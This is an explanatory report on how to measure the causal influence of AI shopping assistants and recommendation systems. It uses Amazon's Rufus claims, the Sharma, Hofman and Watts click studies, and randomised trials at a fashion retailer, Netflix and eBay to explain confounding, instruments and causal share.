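# Measuring how much AI assistants change what users believe and decide

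## Why use followed by action does not show influence

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT or Amazon's Rufus, that answer questions in ordinary language. People consult them about what to buy and, increasingly, about politics and other matters of opinion. An assistant's influence on its users is the difference between what they believe and do after using it and what they would have believed and done otherwise. Most of the difficulty of measuring influence arises because a company can easily record what a user did after a conversation, but nobody can record what the same user would have done without it.

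The problem is older than chatbots. Medical researchers and economists developed most of the vocabulary for it, and it came up again in research on recommendation systems, the software that suggests products or videos. One study of Amazon's product links found that at least three quarters of the clicks would probably have occurred anyway. Shopping is a convenient example for learning the vocabulary because purchases are easy to count and Amazon has published figures about its assistant.

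### Amazon's figures

Rufus answers shoppers' questions in Amazon's app and website, from broad comparisons of running shoes to whether a particular coat is warm enough for winter. On Amazon's results call of 30 October 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy said 250 million customers had used it that year. He said customers who used Rufus during a shopping trip were "60% more likely to complete a purchase", and that it was on track to bring in "over $10 billion in incremental annualized sales" (*AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Amazon also gave the comparison on a web page about its shopping tools, as "60%+ more likely to convert", meaning to buy.

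Three months later the sales figure had grown to "nearly $12 billion in incremental annualized sales", according to Amazon's (2026) results for the fourth quarter of 2025, which also reported more than 300 million Rufus customers. Jassy repeated the 60% comparison on that quarter's earnings call, which PYMNTS covered in *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. In May 2026 Amazon replaced Rufus with a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping (Customer Experience Dive, 2026), and switched to comparing order sizes. In July Amazon (2026) announced that US customers who used the assistant spent over 40% more per order than those who did not. By the end of October Jassy put the difference at 50%, according to Constantin's (2026) *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*.

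The percentages all compare users with non-users, but the figures in billions are described as "incremental" sales, meaning sales that would not have happened otherwise.

### Shoppers who were about to buy

The 60% comparison is between shoppers who chose for themselves whether to use Rufus. Someone who asks Rufus whether a tent will stand up to snow has usually decided to go camping, while someone who scrolls past tents on the train home may have no such plan. The intention to buy leads to both the question and the purchase, so users would buy more often than non-users even if Rufus had no effect. Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause affects both use of a system and the outcome.

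Comparisons of order size have the same weakness. Few people consult an assistant about toothpaste, but many might about a television, so users' orders could be larger even if the answers were no help. The bias can also make the assistant's effect look smaller than it is. If the people who asked were hesitant shoppers, they might buy no more often than others even though the assistant had helped many of them decide.

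Data from outside Amazon fit the idea that intention matters a great deal. *From Scroll to Sold* (Simpson, 2026) describes a panel of 60,000 US Amazon shoppers followed by Sensor Tower, a company that sells market data. Shoppers who used Rufus were 2.74 times as likely to buy as those who didn't. During Amazon's spring sale, when people came for bargains, even heavy users of Rufus largely stopped using it, and a smaller share of shopping sessions ended in a purchase. Simpson concluded that "Rufus doesn't create demand; it reveals it." The panel can't support that conclusion, because a gap between users and non-users cannot prove either that the assistant causes purchases or that it causes none. The size of the gap also depends on who measures it and how. Amazon puts it at 60%, while Sensor Tower puts it at 174% by shopper and roughly 100% by session.

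### The $12 billion

Amazon has published very little about how it arrived at the incremental figure. Jassy gave only the total in the prepared remarks, and the results release contains one sentence on it. The fullest description is in a press article, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*. In it, Smith (2025) reported, without naming a source, that the estimate is based on an internal measure called "downstream impact", which credits Rufus with purchases that result from a conversation, including delayed ones, over a rolling seven days.

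If the measure simply adds up what people buy in the week after a chat, it is a naive estimate that credits the assistant with everything that follows its use. If a customer asks about a tent on Monday and reorders their usual dog food on Thursday, the dog food would count toward the total. A longer window would raise the estimate even if the assistant stayed the same. If Amazon instead subtracts what similar customers spend in a week without Rufus, the figure could be a fair estimate of influence, as long as those customers really are similar. The public cannot tell which method Amazon uses.

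Economists at Amazon developed the measure in 2011 to value a product by what its buyers later spent elsewhere in the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted as Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households*. It worked tolerably for the Kindle, whose owners buy e-books, but badly for the Echo speaker. Former executives said two divisions could both claim revenue from the same Prime subscription, and people familiar with the devices business said its managers pitched the top of the estimated range. These accounts concern devices, and Amazon may well treat Rufus more carefully, but they are a reason not to take the word "incremental" on trust.

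Amazon's researchers certainly know what the word ought to mean. More, Kotwal and colleagues (2024), in *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions*, estimated how much more customers spend because they took some action, such as signing up for a programme, than they would have spent had they not taken it. The paper does not deal with Rufus, but it gives a good idea of what adjustment can achieve without an experiment. The model is

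Y = βD + g(X) + ε

where Y is a customer's spending, D records whether the customer took the action, X is everything Amazon has on file about the customer beforehand (typically some 2,000 variables), g is a function of any shape, and ε is noise. One model predicts spending from the file and another predicts who will take the action. The researchers then check whether customers who took the action despite a low predicted chance of doing so also spent more than predicted. The slope of that relation is β, the estimated effect.

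The method works only if the file contains every important common cause. More and colleagues compared how far two versions of the method fell short by running placebo tests, in which they pretended that customers had taken an action a year earlier than they really did. An action that has not happened yet cannot raise spending, so an unbiased method should give a result near zero. The newer version gave placebo "effects" of 22 to 603 for nine actions, and estimates of 19 to 299 for ten actions at their real dates. More and colleagues conceal the names of the actions, so outsiders cannot match the two lists, but the bias is plainly of the same order as the estimated effects. The newer version reduced the bias by about 2% on average compared with the older one. Adjustment is probably even harder with an AI assistant, because the confounder is often a wish that arose that same afternoon, which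 last year's purchase history does not record.

### Counterfactual and causal share

Suppose that of 1,000 shoppers who asked a shop's assistant a question, 300 bought something. Of another 1,000 comparable shoppers, who could not ask because the shop had not switched the assistant on for them, 225 bought. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

The counterfactual is what the same users would have believed or done without the assistant, or with a different one. The comparable group gives an estimate of 225 purchases, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 300 − 225 = 75 purchases. The naive estimate credits the assistant with all 300. The causal share is the fraction of credited activity that would not have happened without the system, here 75/300, or 25%.

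The example can also include 1,000 shoppers who saw the assistant but ignored it, of whom 188 bought. The shoppers who asked, 300 of whom bought, were 60% more likely to buy than those who ignored it, the same gap Amazon reports for Rufus. The assistant caused 75 of the 112 extra purchases, and the other 37 came from the stronger intentions of people who ask. This split can't be worked out from the 300 and 188 purchases alone. If 300 of the comparable shoppers had bought instead of 225, the gap would still have been 60%, but the assistant would have had no influence.

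Even if Amazon's users and non-users were truly comparable, a 60% rise would mean that Rufus caused 37.5% of users' purchases, not 60%. Users would make 160 purchases for every 100 they would have made without the assistant, so it would have caused 60 of the 160. Most purchases after a Rufus conversation would therefore have happened anyway.

The 75 is a net figure. If the assistant talked 120 shoppers into buying and 45 out of it, for instance by telling them that a coat was not waterproof, the totals would still be 300 and 225. The same totals could result from anything between 75 purchases caused with none prevented and 300 caused with 225 prevented. If the assistant prevented any purchases, more than 25% of the 300 depended on it (40% in this example), so the net share is a minimum. The extreme case is implausible for a shop but less so for political conversations, which could push people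 in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. A count of purchases also misses shoppers who would have bought a kettle anyway but chose a different one on the assistant's advice.

### Chance as a source of comparable groups

The example assumed that the shoppers without the assistant were comparable to those with it. Each shopper has two potential outcomes, one with the assistant and one without, and an observer sees only one of them. Random assignment uses something like a coin toss to decide who gets the assistant. In large groups, this balances every characteristic about evenly between the two sides, including unrecorded intentions, and no list of 2,000 variables can guarantee that balance.

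A shop can randomly choose which shoppers see an invitation to use its assistant, but it cannot make them use it. For example, it might show the invitation to half of 20,000 shoppers, while the rest can still find the assistant in a menu.

| | Invited | Not invited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 10,000 | 10,000 | |
| Asked the assistant | 3,000 | 1,000 | 20 percentage points |
| Bought something | 2,150 | 2,000 | 1.5 percentage points |

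The safe comparison is between everyone invited and everyone not invited. Comparing the 3,000 invited shoppers who asked with the 7,000 who did not would bring back the confounding, because those shoppers chose for themselves whether to ask. The safe comparison gives the intent-to-treat effect (ITT), the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. Here the ITT is 1.5 percentage points. The shop can use it to judge whether the invitation is worth showing, but it understates the effect of a conversation, since most of the people invited never had one.

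The invitation can serve as an instrument, a source of variation that changes exposure and affects the outcome only through that exposure. How much it changes exposure is the first stage, in this case 20 points. Dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on exposure gives the Wald ratio, after the statistician Abraham Wald:

(0.215 − 0.200) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.20 = 0.075

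The invitation led to 2,000 more askers and 150 more purchases, or 75 more purchases per 1,000 additional askers. This is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect on people whose exposure was changed by the instrument, here the invitation. It does not measure the effect on the roughly 1,000 invited shoppers who would have found the assistant anyway, or on the 7,000 who ignored the invitation. Enthusiasts who always use an assistant may respond to it quite differently from people who needed prompting.

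The division is valid only under certain assumptions. One is the exclusion restriction, which requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the exposure. An invitation that reads "Ask about our tents" may remind people that they need a tent. If that reminder sells 50 tents to shoppers who never ask anything, conversations account for only 100 of the 150 extra purchases, and the true effect is 5 points, not the 7.5 given by the ratio. The error equals the direct effect divided by the first stage, so a weak first stage magnifies it. If the invitation had raised use by 2 points instead of 20, the same 50 tents would have added 25 points to the estimate.

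Monotonicity is the assumption that the instrument does not raise some people's exposure while lowering others'. It would fail if the invitation led 2,500 shoppers to ask the assistant but put off 500 who would otherwise have asked. The first stage would still be 20 points. If a conversation raised the chance of buying by 8 points in the first group and 20 points in the second, the invitation would add 200 purchases and prevent 100. The Wald ratio would then be 5 points, lower than the effect in either group.

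Even when both assumptions hold, a small first stage makes the estimate imprecise. With 20,000 shoppers, the 95% confidence interval around the 7.5 points runs from about 2 to 13. The invitation changed the behaviour of only a fifth of the shoppers, so the measurable difference is a fifth of what it would be if everyone had done as assigned. To match the precision of an experiment in which everyone did, the shop would need roughly 25 times as many people.

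Researchers outside a company can rarely assign exposure at random themselves. Instead, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control, such as an outage, that changes some people's exposure in a nearly random way, and use it as the instrument. The calculation is the same, but the assumptions are harder to defend because nobody designed the event to satisfy them.

### Effects on beliefs

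Beliefs can't be counted the way purchases can, so experimenters ask people to place themselves on a scale, and different studies use different scales. To compare results, they often report a standard deviation (SD) effect, which expresses the change as a fraction of the typical spread of answers in the population studied. If support for a policy has a standard deviation of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation raises average support by 5 points, the effect is 5/25 = 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile. The same 5 points would be 0.5 SD in a group with a standard deviation of 10, so a large SD effect may partly reflect how much the participants already agreed with one another.

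An effect can also look smaller in standard deviations than as a causal share. In the invented shop, a quarter of the purchases depended on the assistant, but the 75 extra purchases per 1,000 are an effect of only about 0.18 standard deviations, which many readers would overlook.

Persuasion is communication that changes what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting their biases, though researchers disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation. The count of 75 purchases would be the same whether the assistant caused them by correctly explaining which tent withstands snow or by inventing a shortage of tents.

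## How the Amazon study separated caused clicks from convenient ones

A recommendation link is easier to study than a conversation because a shopper either clicks on it or does not. On Amazon, for example, the page for a pair of gloves might show a winter hat under "Customers who bought this also bought". Analysts used to value such links by counting clicks, and they credited recommendations with roughly 10–30% of the activity and revenue on the sites they examined. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) tried to work out how many of the page visits from these clicks would have happened without the links.

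Someone shopping for gloves is probably interested in other winter clothes too. Without the link, they might have searched for a hat and arrived at the same page. In that case, the link made the visit easier but did not cause it. Sharma and colleagues call this problem correlated demand, and the same confounding affects Amazon's figures for Rufus. The way Amazon chose the links makes the problem worse. It used records of what the same customers bought, so the links mostly connected products that the same people wanted anyway. A system that perfectly predicted which page each shopper was about to open would get many clicks without causing any visits.

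### The browsing records

Sharma worked at Cornell University and Hofman and Watts at Microsoft Research, so they could not switch off Amazon's recommendations for a random half of its customers. Instead, they used the browsing histories of people who had installed the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and had agreed to share their data. The toolbar recorded the address of every page they opened, with the time and an anonymous identifier. From the visits to Amazon between September 2013 and May 2014, the researchers removed likely bots, sellers and publishers, along with products that hardly anyone viewed. That left 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million users to 1.38 million products.

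The study was possible because Amazon's web addresses contained a code showing which kind of link the visitor had clicked. In one session that Sharma and colleagues reproduce, a user searches for the writer George Saunders, opens *Tenth of December* from the search results, and then opens an earlier book, *CivilWarLand in Bad Decline*, from the row of recommendations. The codes mark the first book as a search result and the second as a recommendation. So the researchers could count how many people reached any product's page on any day directly (by searching or ordinary browsing) and how many did so by clicking a recommendation.

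Recommendations of all kinds accounted for about 30% of page views. The share fell to about 25% in the winter holiday season, perhaps because people buying presents know what they are looking for. Across product categories, it ranged from just under 30% for books to over half for shoes and clothing. We can't tell from click counts whether shoppers discover more shoes than books through recommendations, or whether people who want shoes look at many pairs however they get to them.

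For the rest of the study, the researchers considered only clicks on the "Customers who bought this also bought" row of a product's page. They call that product the focal product. In the example, the gloves are the focal product and the hat is the recommended one.

### Causal and convenience clicks

A causal click, in the terms of Sharma and colleagues, brings someone to a page they would not otherwise have visited. A convenience click gives someone a quicker route to a page they would have found anyway. Suppose that v people view the gloves on a given day and r of them click through to the hat. Some of the viewers, v′ of them, might have gone on to the hat without any link. Then

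r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′

The first term is the number of causal clicks, where ρ (rho) is the causal click rate, the chance that a viewer who would not have reached the hat page on their own clicks the link. The second term is the number of convenience clicks, where σ (sigma) is the fraction of the v′ viewers who would have reached the hat page anyway. If Amazon removed the link, the causal clicks would disappear, and the viewers who made the convenience clicks would search instead.

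The browsing records supply v and r but none of the other three quantities. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gloves normally get 20 visits a day and 3 of those visitors click on the hat. Perhaps none of the 20 was thinking of a hat and the link attracted 15% of them, in which case all three clicks are causal, or perhaps three of them already wanted a hat and no click is causal. Data from more ordinary days does not show which explanation is right, because a cold spell increases both the number of people looking at gloves and the number who want a hat.

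### A rush of visitors as the instrument

What would settle it is a day on which many more people look at the gloves for a reason that has nothing to do with hats. Suppose someone on television praises the gloves, and the page gets 220 visits instead of 20, and 9 clicks on the hat instead of 3. If the number of people who wanted a hat anyway is the same on both days, then v′ and σv′ are the same too, and subtracting the ordinary day from the unusual one removes them:

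9 − 3 = ρ(220 − 20)

ρ = 6/200 = 3%

The additional visitors clicked 3% of the time, and the usual visitors 15%. If the link was no more attractive to the usual visitors than to the additional ones, it caused at most 3% of the 20 usual visitors to click, which is 0.6 of their three clicks. The causal share is then at most 0.6/3, or 20%.

This is the same Wald ratio as in the shop invitation example. The rush is the instrument, visits to the gloves page are the exposure, and clicks on the hat link are the outcome. The exclusion restriction fails if whatever caused the rush also made people want a hat, even though nobody can click the link without opening the gloves page.

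Sharma and colleagues give a real example of how that can happen. In January 2013, Saunders promoted *Tenth of December* on the American television show *The Colbert Report*. Many people then visited the book's Amazon page, and some clicked from there to his earlier books. But the appearance could well have raised interest in all of these books, and some viewers would have searched for *Pastoralia* without seeing a link to it. Earlier researchers used such events, including a book's appearance on Oprah Winfrey's show, and tried to correct for the wider interest by comparing the recommended books with similar books that had no link. It is hard to check whether such a correction has worked.

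The 2015 study instead kept only those rushes during which direct visits to the recommended product stayed flat. If the television appearance had made people want *Pastoralia*, some of them would presumably have searched for it, and the referral codes would show those searches. Flat direct traffic is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, that interest in the recommended product did not change. A person who already wants *Pastoralia* and sees the link will probably click it instead of searching. If two of the six additional clicks on the hat came from people who already wanted a hat, direct traffic could look just as flat, but the true causal rate would be 4/200, or 2%. This kind of error makes the estimate too high, so it does not undermine the conclusion that most clicks are convenience clicks.

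### Choosing the shocks

Earlier studies started from an event and then checked what it had done to traffic. Sharma and colleagues searched the records for sudden jumps in traffic, which they call shocks, and did not need to know what had caused each one. A day counted as a shock if it met these conditions:

- The product had at least five times its median daily visits over the nine months.
- It also had at least five times the previous day's visits, and five times the daily average of the previous week.
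- At least ten different users visited it.
- It had some visits on at least five of the seven days before the shock, and likewise afterwards.

The jumps had to be large because clicks on recommendations are rare. They also had to be sudden because other things, such as the order of search results, change over a longer period, which would make direct visits to the hat a poor guide to how many people wanted one. The researchers found 4,774 shocks to 4,126 products. Most involved fewer than 100 recorded visits, the largest involved 628, and most led to no recorded clicks on the recommendations. A single shock is therefore almost useless, so the estimate averages over thousands. The researchers admit that the fivefold thresholds are arbitrary, but requiring a tenfold jump over the median and the previous day gave qualitatively the same results.

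Sharma and colleagues also had to define "flat". They took the difference between the highest and lowest daily numbers of direct visits to a recommended product, from a week before the shock through the day itself, and required it to be no more than (1 − β) times the jump in visits to the focal product. If β is 1, direct visits must be constant, and if it is 0, they may vary by as much as the shock itself. They chose β = 0.7, discarded every shock for which any recommended product broke the rule, and kept 4,314 shocks, about 90% of the total.

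Visits to the gloves jumped by 200, so the rule would allow direct visits to the hat to vary by 0.3 × 200 = 60 a day. That is a loose limit when the estimate depends on six additional clicks. The researchers inspected shocks by hand and found that direct visits in the accepted ones typically varied much less than the rule allowed. In their example, the focal product gained hundreds of visits while direct visits to the recommended one varied by a handful. In a typical rejected case, traffic to the two products rose together.

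A stricter setting of β is not necessarily better. Most products with perfectly constant direct traffic get hardly any visits, and few people click on links to them for any reason. Raising β therefore lowers the estimated causal click rate both by removing correlated demand, as intended, and by removing the more interesting recommendations, which biases the estimate downwards. The estimate fell steadily from about 4% at β = 0 to about 3% at β = 0.7, and the curve doesn't show how much of the fall was bias. *Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) later described the shock method as "manually tuned" and obtained a similar result from the same records using a statistical test instead of the hand-set rule.

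### A causal share of about a quarter

The 3% is the rate at which the additional visitors clicked on any product in the row. To turn it into a causal share, Sharma and colleagues multiplied each focal product's rate by its visits in the week before the shock, added up the results, and divided the total by all the clicks recorded in that week:

λ = Σρv / Σr ≈ 25%

The study pooled the products because many had no clicks in the week before the shock, which left their individual shares undefined. On this estimate, at least three quarters of the clicks would probably have occurred anyway. The causal rate was lower than the naive rate across the main product categories. For ebooks and toys, for example, people clicked on recommendations in more than 15% of visits, but the causal rate was 5% or lower.

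The result does not depend heavily on the choice of β. If the rate were 4%, as it was when the researchers accepted every shock, roughly a third of the clicks would be causal and the rest would still be convenience clicks.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated that if the 25% held for all recommendation traffic on Amazon, recommendations would have caused about 8% of page views, not the 30% that a count of clicks suggests. This is an extrapolation, because the 30% includes personalised suggestions and other links that the study did not test. The 8% is plausible, though, because Kumar and Hosanagar (2018), in *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand*, later ran a randomised trial at a fashion retailer and found that recommendations raised product page views by 7.5%.

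### Why 25% is an upper bound

The researchers assume that none of the visitors in the week before the shock would have found the recommended product on their own, because they cannot observe how many would have. In the invented case, they therefore apply the 3% to all 20 usual visitors, which gives 0.6 causal clicks. If ten of those visitors might have gone on to the hat anyway, only the other ten could produce causal clicks, so the expected number would be 0.3 and the causal share would be 10% instead of 20%. The assumption contradicts the researchers' own conclusion that most clicks are convenience clicks, but they chose it deliberately, since assuming any other number of such visitors would make the causal share smaller.

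Sharma and colleagues have another reason to expect that 25% is too high. Each shock measures what the links on one page add while the rest of Amazon still has recommendations. If every recommendation disappeared, shoppers would learn to search more and would still find the products they already knew about, so the effect of the whole system would be smaller than the sum of its links' effects. This seems reasonable, but the study has no data on it. Shoppers might also visit less often if the site had no recommendations, which would make the effect larger.

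### Whether a rush brings the usual kind of visitor

Both arguments depend on the 3% also applying to the usual visitors. Strictly, it is a local average treatment effect (LATE) for people who respond to shocks. The usual visitors clicked about four times as often as the additional ones. The researchers attribute the difference to the usual visitors' existing interest in the recommended products, but the same difference would appear if people who arrive because of a shock were less inclined to browse. Someone who has followed a link in a friend's message, for example, may glance at the gloves and leave. If the links caused the usual visitors to click 6% of the time, twice the rate of the additional visitors, the causal share could be as high as 50%, and at 12% every click could be causal.

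Evidence from news sites suggests that how people arrive at a site matters. Pew Research Center's *Social, Search and Direct* (2014) analysed US traffic to 26 popular news sites from April to June 2013. People who typed a site's address or used a bookmark viewed about 25 of its pages a month, while those who came from Facebook or a search engine viewed four or five. Much of the gap arose because the first group visited three times as often, but they also viewed nearly twice as many pages per visit. A twofold difference on Amazon would raise the upper bound from 25% to about 50%. But shoppers may behave differently from news readers, and Sharma and colleagues found no significant change on shock days in the mix of outside websites that visitors came from, except for ebooks.

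They also compared visitors' interests during shocks and in ordinary traffic. They defined a user's affinity for a product as the fraction of that user's page views that went to the product's category. High-affinity visitors were more common during shocks, which is evidence against the idea that shocks mainly bring indifferent onlookers. However, a person who opened one Amazon page in nine months, to see an ebook mentioned on television, would have the highest possible affinity for it. There were probably quite a few people like that, because the records contain only about 11 visits per user on average. Even an ebook enthusiast may want one particular title and not want to look at others.

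For all the clicks to be causal, the usual visitors would have to be four times as responsive as the additional ones, and nothing in the records or in Pew's figures suggests a difference that large. A twofold difference is easier to believe. The claim that a large part of the clicks would have happened anyway is therefore better supported than the figure of three quarters.

### Discounts, holidays and popular products

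If the gloves attract a crowd because they are half price, the hat next to them looks expensive and fewer people than usual may click on it, which would make the estimated causal rate too low. Amazon did not make past prices available, so Sharma and colleagues looked for other signs of sales. About 3% of visits to shocked ebooks came from websites that advertise deals, compared with almost none on other days, and leaving those visits out made little difference to the estimate. They also looked up the price histories of 30 shocked products by hand and noticed no change on the day of the shock. If those 30 were a random sample, sales are unlikely to have caused more than about a tenth of the shocks.

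Shocks were concentrated in the holiday season, when people shop differently, but excluding those between 15 November and 31 December did not change the results significantly. Ebooks were overrepresented among the shocks and DVDs were underrepresented. This probably matters little, because the causal click rate varied only slightly among the five largest categories.

A harder problem is that the shocked products were more popular than the average product on Amazon. The researchers did not have enough data to correct for this by giving more weight to the shocks that resembled ordinary traffic, which would have required separate estimates for each combination of category, popularity and visitor interest. The causal share for obscure products therefore remains unknown. It could well be higher, because shoppers are less likely to find them on their own.

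The row of links has also changed since 2014. According to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Replacing Product Suggestions With Ads*, sponsored products have taken over much of the space that once held suggestions based on other customers' purchases, and they look the same as those suggestions. Advertisers pay to show their products to shoppers who might not otherwise have thought of them, so the share of clicks that these links cause could be quite different.

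### Page views, purchases and beliefs

The study measured page views on one website. The toolbar could not identify what users did on encrypted pages, so Sharma and colleagues had no reliable record of purchases. The causal share of purchases could be higher or lower than 25%. It would be lower if people who reach the hat only because of a link are less likely to buy it than people who wanted a hat all along. It would be higher if they are more likely to buy, perhaps because the link showed them something they had not known existed. A causal click that ends in a purchase also does not always add a sale, since a shopper who buys a wool hat found through a link might otherwise have searched for and bought a fleece one.

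Amazon's records contain no information about beliefs, and the method would be hard to adapt to measure them. The method works because people who want a hat can reach its page by more than one route, and Amazon's referral codes record which one they took. A person who adopts a political view after talking to an AI assistant might have reached the same view by reading a newspaper, but the assistant's records would not show that other route.

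## Checking such estimates against randomised trials

Sharma and colleagues could not run a trial on Amazon, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate their 25% estimate is. Other companies have run trials on recommendations and advertisements, and some have let researchers compare the results with estimates based on ordinary records.

### Hiding recommendations from some visitors

In a trial at a fashion retailer, Kumar and Hosanagar found that recommendations raised page views by 7.5%. They also counted how often shoppers reached the recommended products without any links.

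The retailer, a mid-sized American company, sold about 35,000 products on its website. For nine weeks in spring 2015, it randomly assigned visits to one of two versions of the site. In about 435,000 visits, each product's page recommended up to four similar products, such as other women's tops. In another 434,000 visits, the pages showed no recommendations, so shoppers had to find similar products by browsing or searching.

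With the links, shoppers made an average of 0.267 visits to recommended products after each product they viewed. Without the links, they made 0.176, about two thirds as many. They spent $0.565 on the recommended products with the links and $0.482 without them, so about 85% of that spending would have happened anyway. Kumar and Hosanagar point out that shoppers may already have seen similar tops side by side in search results or recognised a designer's style.

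These are averages per product viewed, and the links also led people to view more products. Counting per visit is safer because the retailer randomised visits, not product views. The average visit then included 0.76 views of recommended products with the links and 0.44 without. On that basis, about 58% of the views and 75% of the spending would have happened without the links.

By either calculation, the links caused at least a third of the later views. They probably caused an even larger share of the views that came from clicks, because shoppers found some of those products by searching even when the links were there. The upper bound for Amazon was only 25%, but both results could be right, because a book is easy to search for by name, whereas the retailer's women's tops filled more than 20 pages.

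The trial also shows how convenience clicks work. The links raised product pages per visit from 2.77 to 3.10, but total web pages rose only from 11.44 to 11.54, so shoppers apparently opened fewer category and search pages.

Kumar and Hosanagar estimate that the links raised sales by 11%, but this may be too high for the retailer as a whole. The links made shoppers less likely to buy the product they were looking at and more likely to buy one of the alternatives. The 11% figure adds each product's sales to those of its recommended alternatives. Someone who moves from one top to another and buys the second therefore seems to count twice, once as a buyer of an alternative and once as a buyer of a product they viewed. Products' own sales, which should include each purchase once, rose by about 5%.

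### Netflix with worse recommendations

Recommendations account for 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing on Netflix, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). This naive figure is almost bound to be high because the homepage consists largely of recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much people would watch if the recommendations were worse.

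They built a model in which a title's appeal to a particular user on a particular day is

u = t·c + β + ε

where t stands for the user's current tastes, which the model works out from their viewing history, c for the title's characteristics, β for a bonus that the title gets if the homepage recommends it, and ε for chance. The user watches whichever title has the highest u, or nothing at all. The difficulty is to separate β from t·c, because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to enjoy them. The researchers relied on the fact that Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to its recommendations in order to learn from the responses. They accounted for what the system knew about each user and treated the remaining differences in what users saw as random.

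Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to data from about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025, then simulated other ways of filling the homepage. They defined engagement as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Showing random titles would reduce engagement by 16%, showing everyone the same popular titles by 12%, and using an algorithm of the kind Netflix used ten years earlier by 4%.

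Dividing the 16% by the 80% would not give a causal share. The 80% is a share of hours, while the 16% is the fall in the chance of watching anything when good recommendations are replaced with random ones, not removed altogether. The researchers also think their estimates are probably too low, because users would lose trust in a homepage full of poor suggestions. Even so, if the model is roughly right, people would still watch something on most of the days they do now.

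The model also measures confounding directly. Users are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends than an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of this gap to selection, meaning that the chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway, and the rest to the recommendations. A naive comparison would therefore make the recommendations' effect look about twice as large as it is. The effect on the users Netflix chose was also about seven times what it would have been on an average user, so a trial that recommended titles to people at random would greatly understate what the recommendations do in practice.

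To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Netflix gave each group more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the others. The researchers measured how much viewing moved to other titles, and how much was lost, when a title became less prominent. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is good evidence that the model captures how viewers switch between titles. It is weaker evidence for the 16% estimate, because the experiment changed the homepage no more than Netflix's routine tests do, and a random homepage would be a far larger change. Netflix also employed or paid all six researchers.

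### The split-door criterion

Netflix's researchers could use randomness that the company had created. Outsiders must find randomness in the records, and those using the shock method looked for sudden rushes of visitors. The split-door criterion, a later method by Sharma and colleagues, also works when there is no rush.

The name refers to splitting visits to a recommended product by the "door" people came through. In the earlier example of gloves with a link to a hat, some people reach the hat's page by clicking the link and others go there directly. The direct visits are an auxiliary outcome, meaning that they depend on the same demand but are not affected by the link. If direct visits to the hat vary independently of visits to the gloves, demand for the hat is probably not bringing people to the gloves.

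In a simple linear version, let X be the daily visits to the gloves, S the direct visits to the hat, and U the demand for the hat:

X = aU + other causes

S = bU + noise

Cov(X, S) = ab·Var(U)

The covariance measures whether X and S tend to rise and fall together. If it is zero and b is not, then either a is zero, meaning demand for the hat does not affect visits to the gloves, or U did not vary during the period. Either way, changes in demand for the hat cannot explain why clicks rise when visits to the gloves rise.

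The argument depends on two assumptions that nobody can fully test. Sharma and colleagues call the first connectedness: anything that affects both visits to the gloves and clicks on the hat must also affect direct visits to the hat. It would fail if some people who wanted a hat only reached it through the link. The second is that two series that look unrelated have no common cause. It would fail if, for example, cold weather raised direct visits to the hat through one route and lowered them by exactly the same amount through another. Such exact cancellation is unlikely for products that people tend to want together.

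Sharma and colleagues applied the criterion to the same toolbar records. They divided the nine months into 15-day periods and examined over 114,000 combinations of a period and a pair of products. For each combination, they compared the real data with versions in which random draws replaced the visits to the focal product. They wanted pairs that were unrelated, so they kept only the combinations with a p-value above 0.95, because statisticians usually treat a low p-value as evidence that two things are related. More than 7,000 combinations met this threshold.

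In these periods, people clicked in 2.6% of visits, compared with 9.6% across all pairs of products. The researchers concluded that nearly 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway, though this share ranged from 50% to 80% across product categories. The criterion covered over 5,000 focal products, compared with about 4,000 for the shock method. Lowering the criterion's threshold to 0.80 raised its coverage to about 11,000, but they expected about a fifth of the accepted cases to be invalid.

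The 2.6% may be too high or too low. If the same number of people want a hat every day, the pair can pass the test, and the calculation then counts all of their clicks as causal. In that case, the true share of convenience clicks would be larger than 75%. But the test also tends to select products for which demand is unrelated, and shoppers may be less interested in links between such products, which would partly explain the low click rate. The accepted products had almost the same mix of categories as the rest, but that does not rule out this bias, because two books can be closely related or have nothing in common.

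Agreement with the shock method only modestly supports the estimate, because both methods use the same records and rely on direct visits as a sign of demand. The fashion retailer's trial is more independent evidence. It supports the view that much of the activity would have happened anyway, but not the exact figure.

### Search advertising at eBay

An advertisement, like a recommendation, can get credit for a purchase it did not cause. If someone searches for "eBay", the results may include both an advertisement for eBay and an ordinary link to it. If the person clicks the advertisement and buys something, eBay's records will show a paid click followed by a sale, even though the person was already going to eBay.

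In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) ran a series of large experiments at eBay to measure how many sales paid search advertisements caused. One comparison used randomisation across 210 media markets. The returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates, and advertisements on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit.

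### Facebook campaigns

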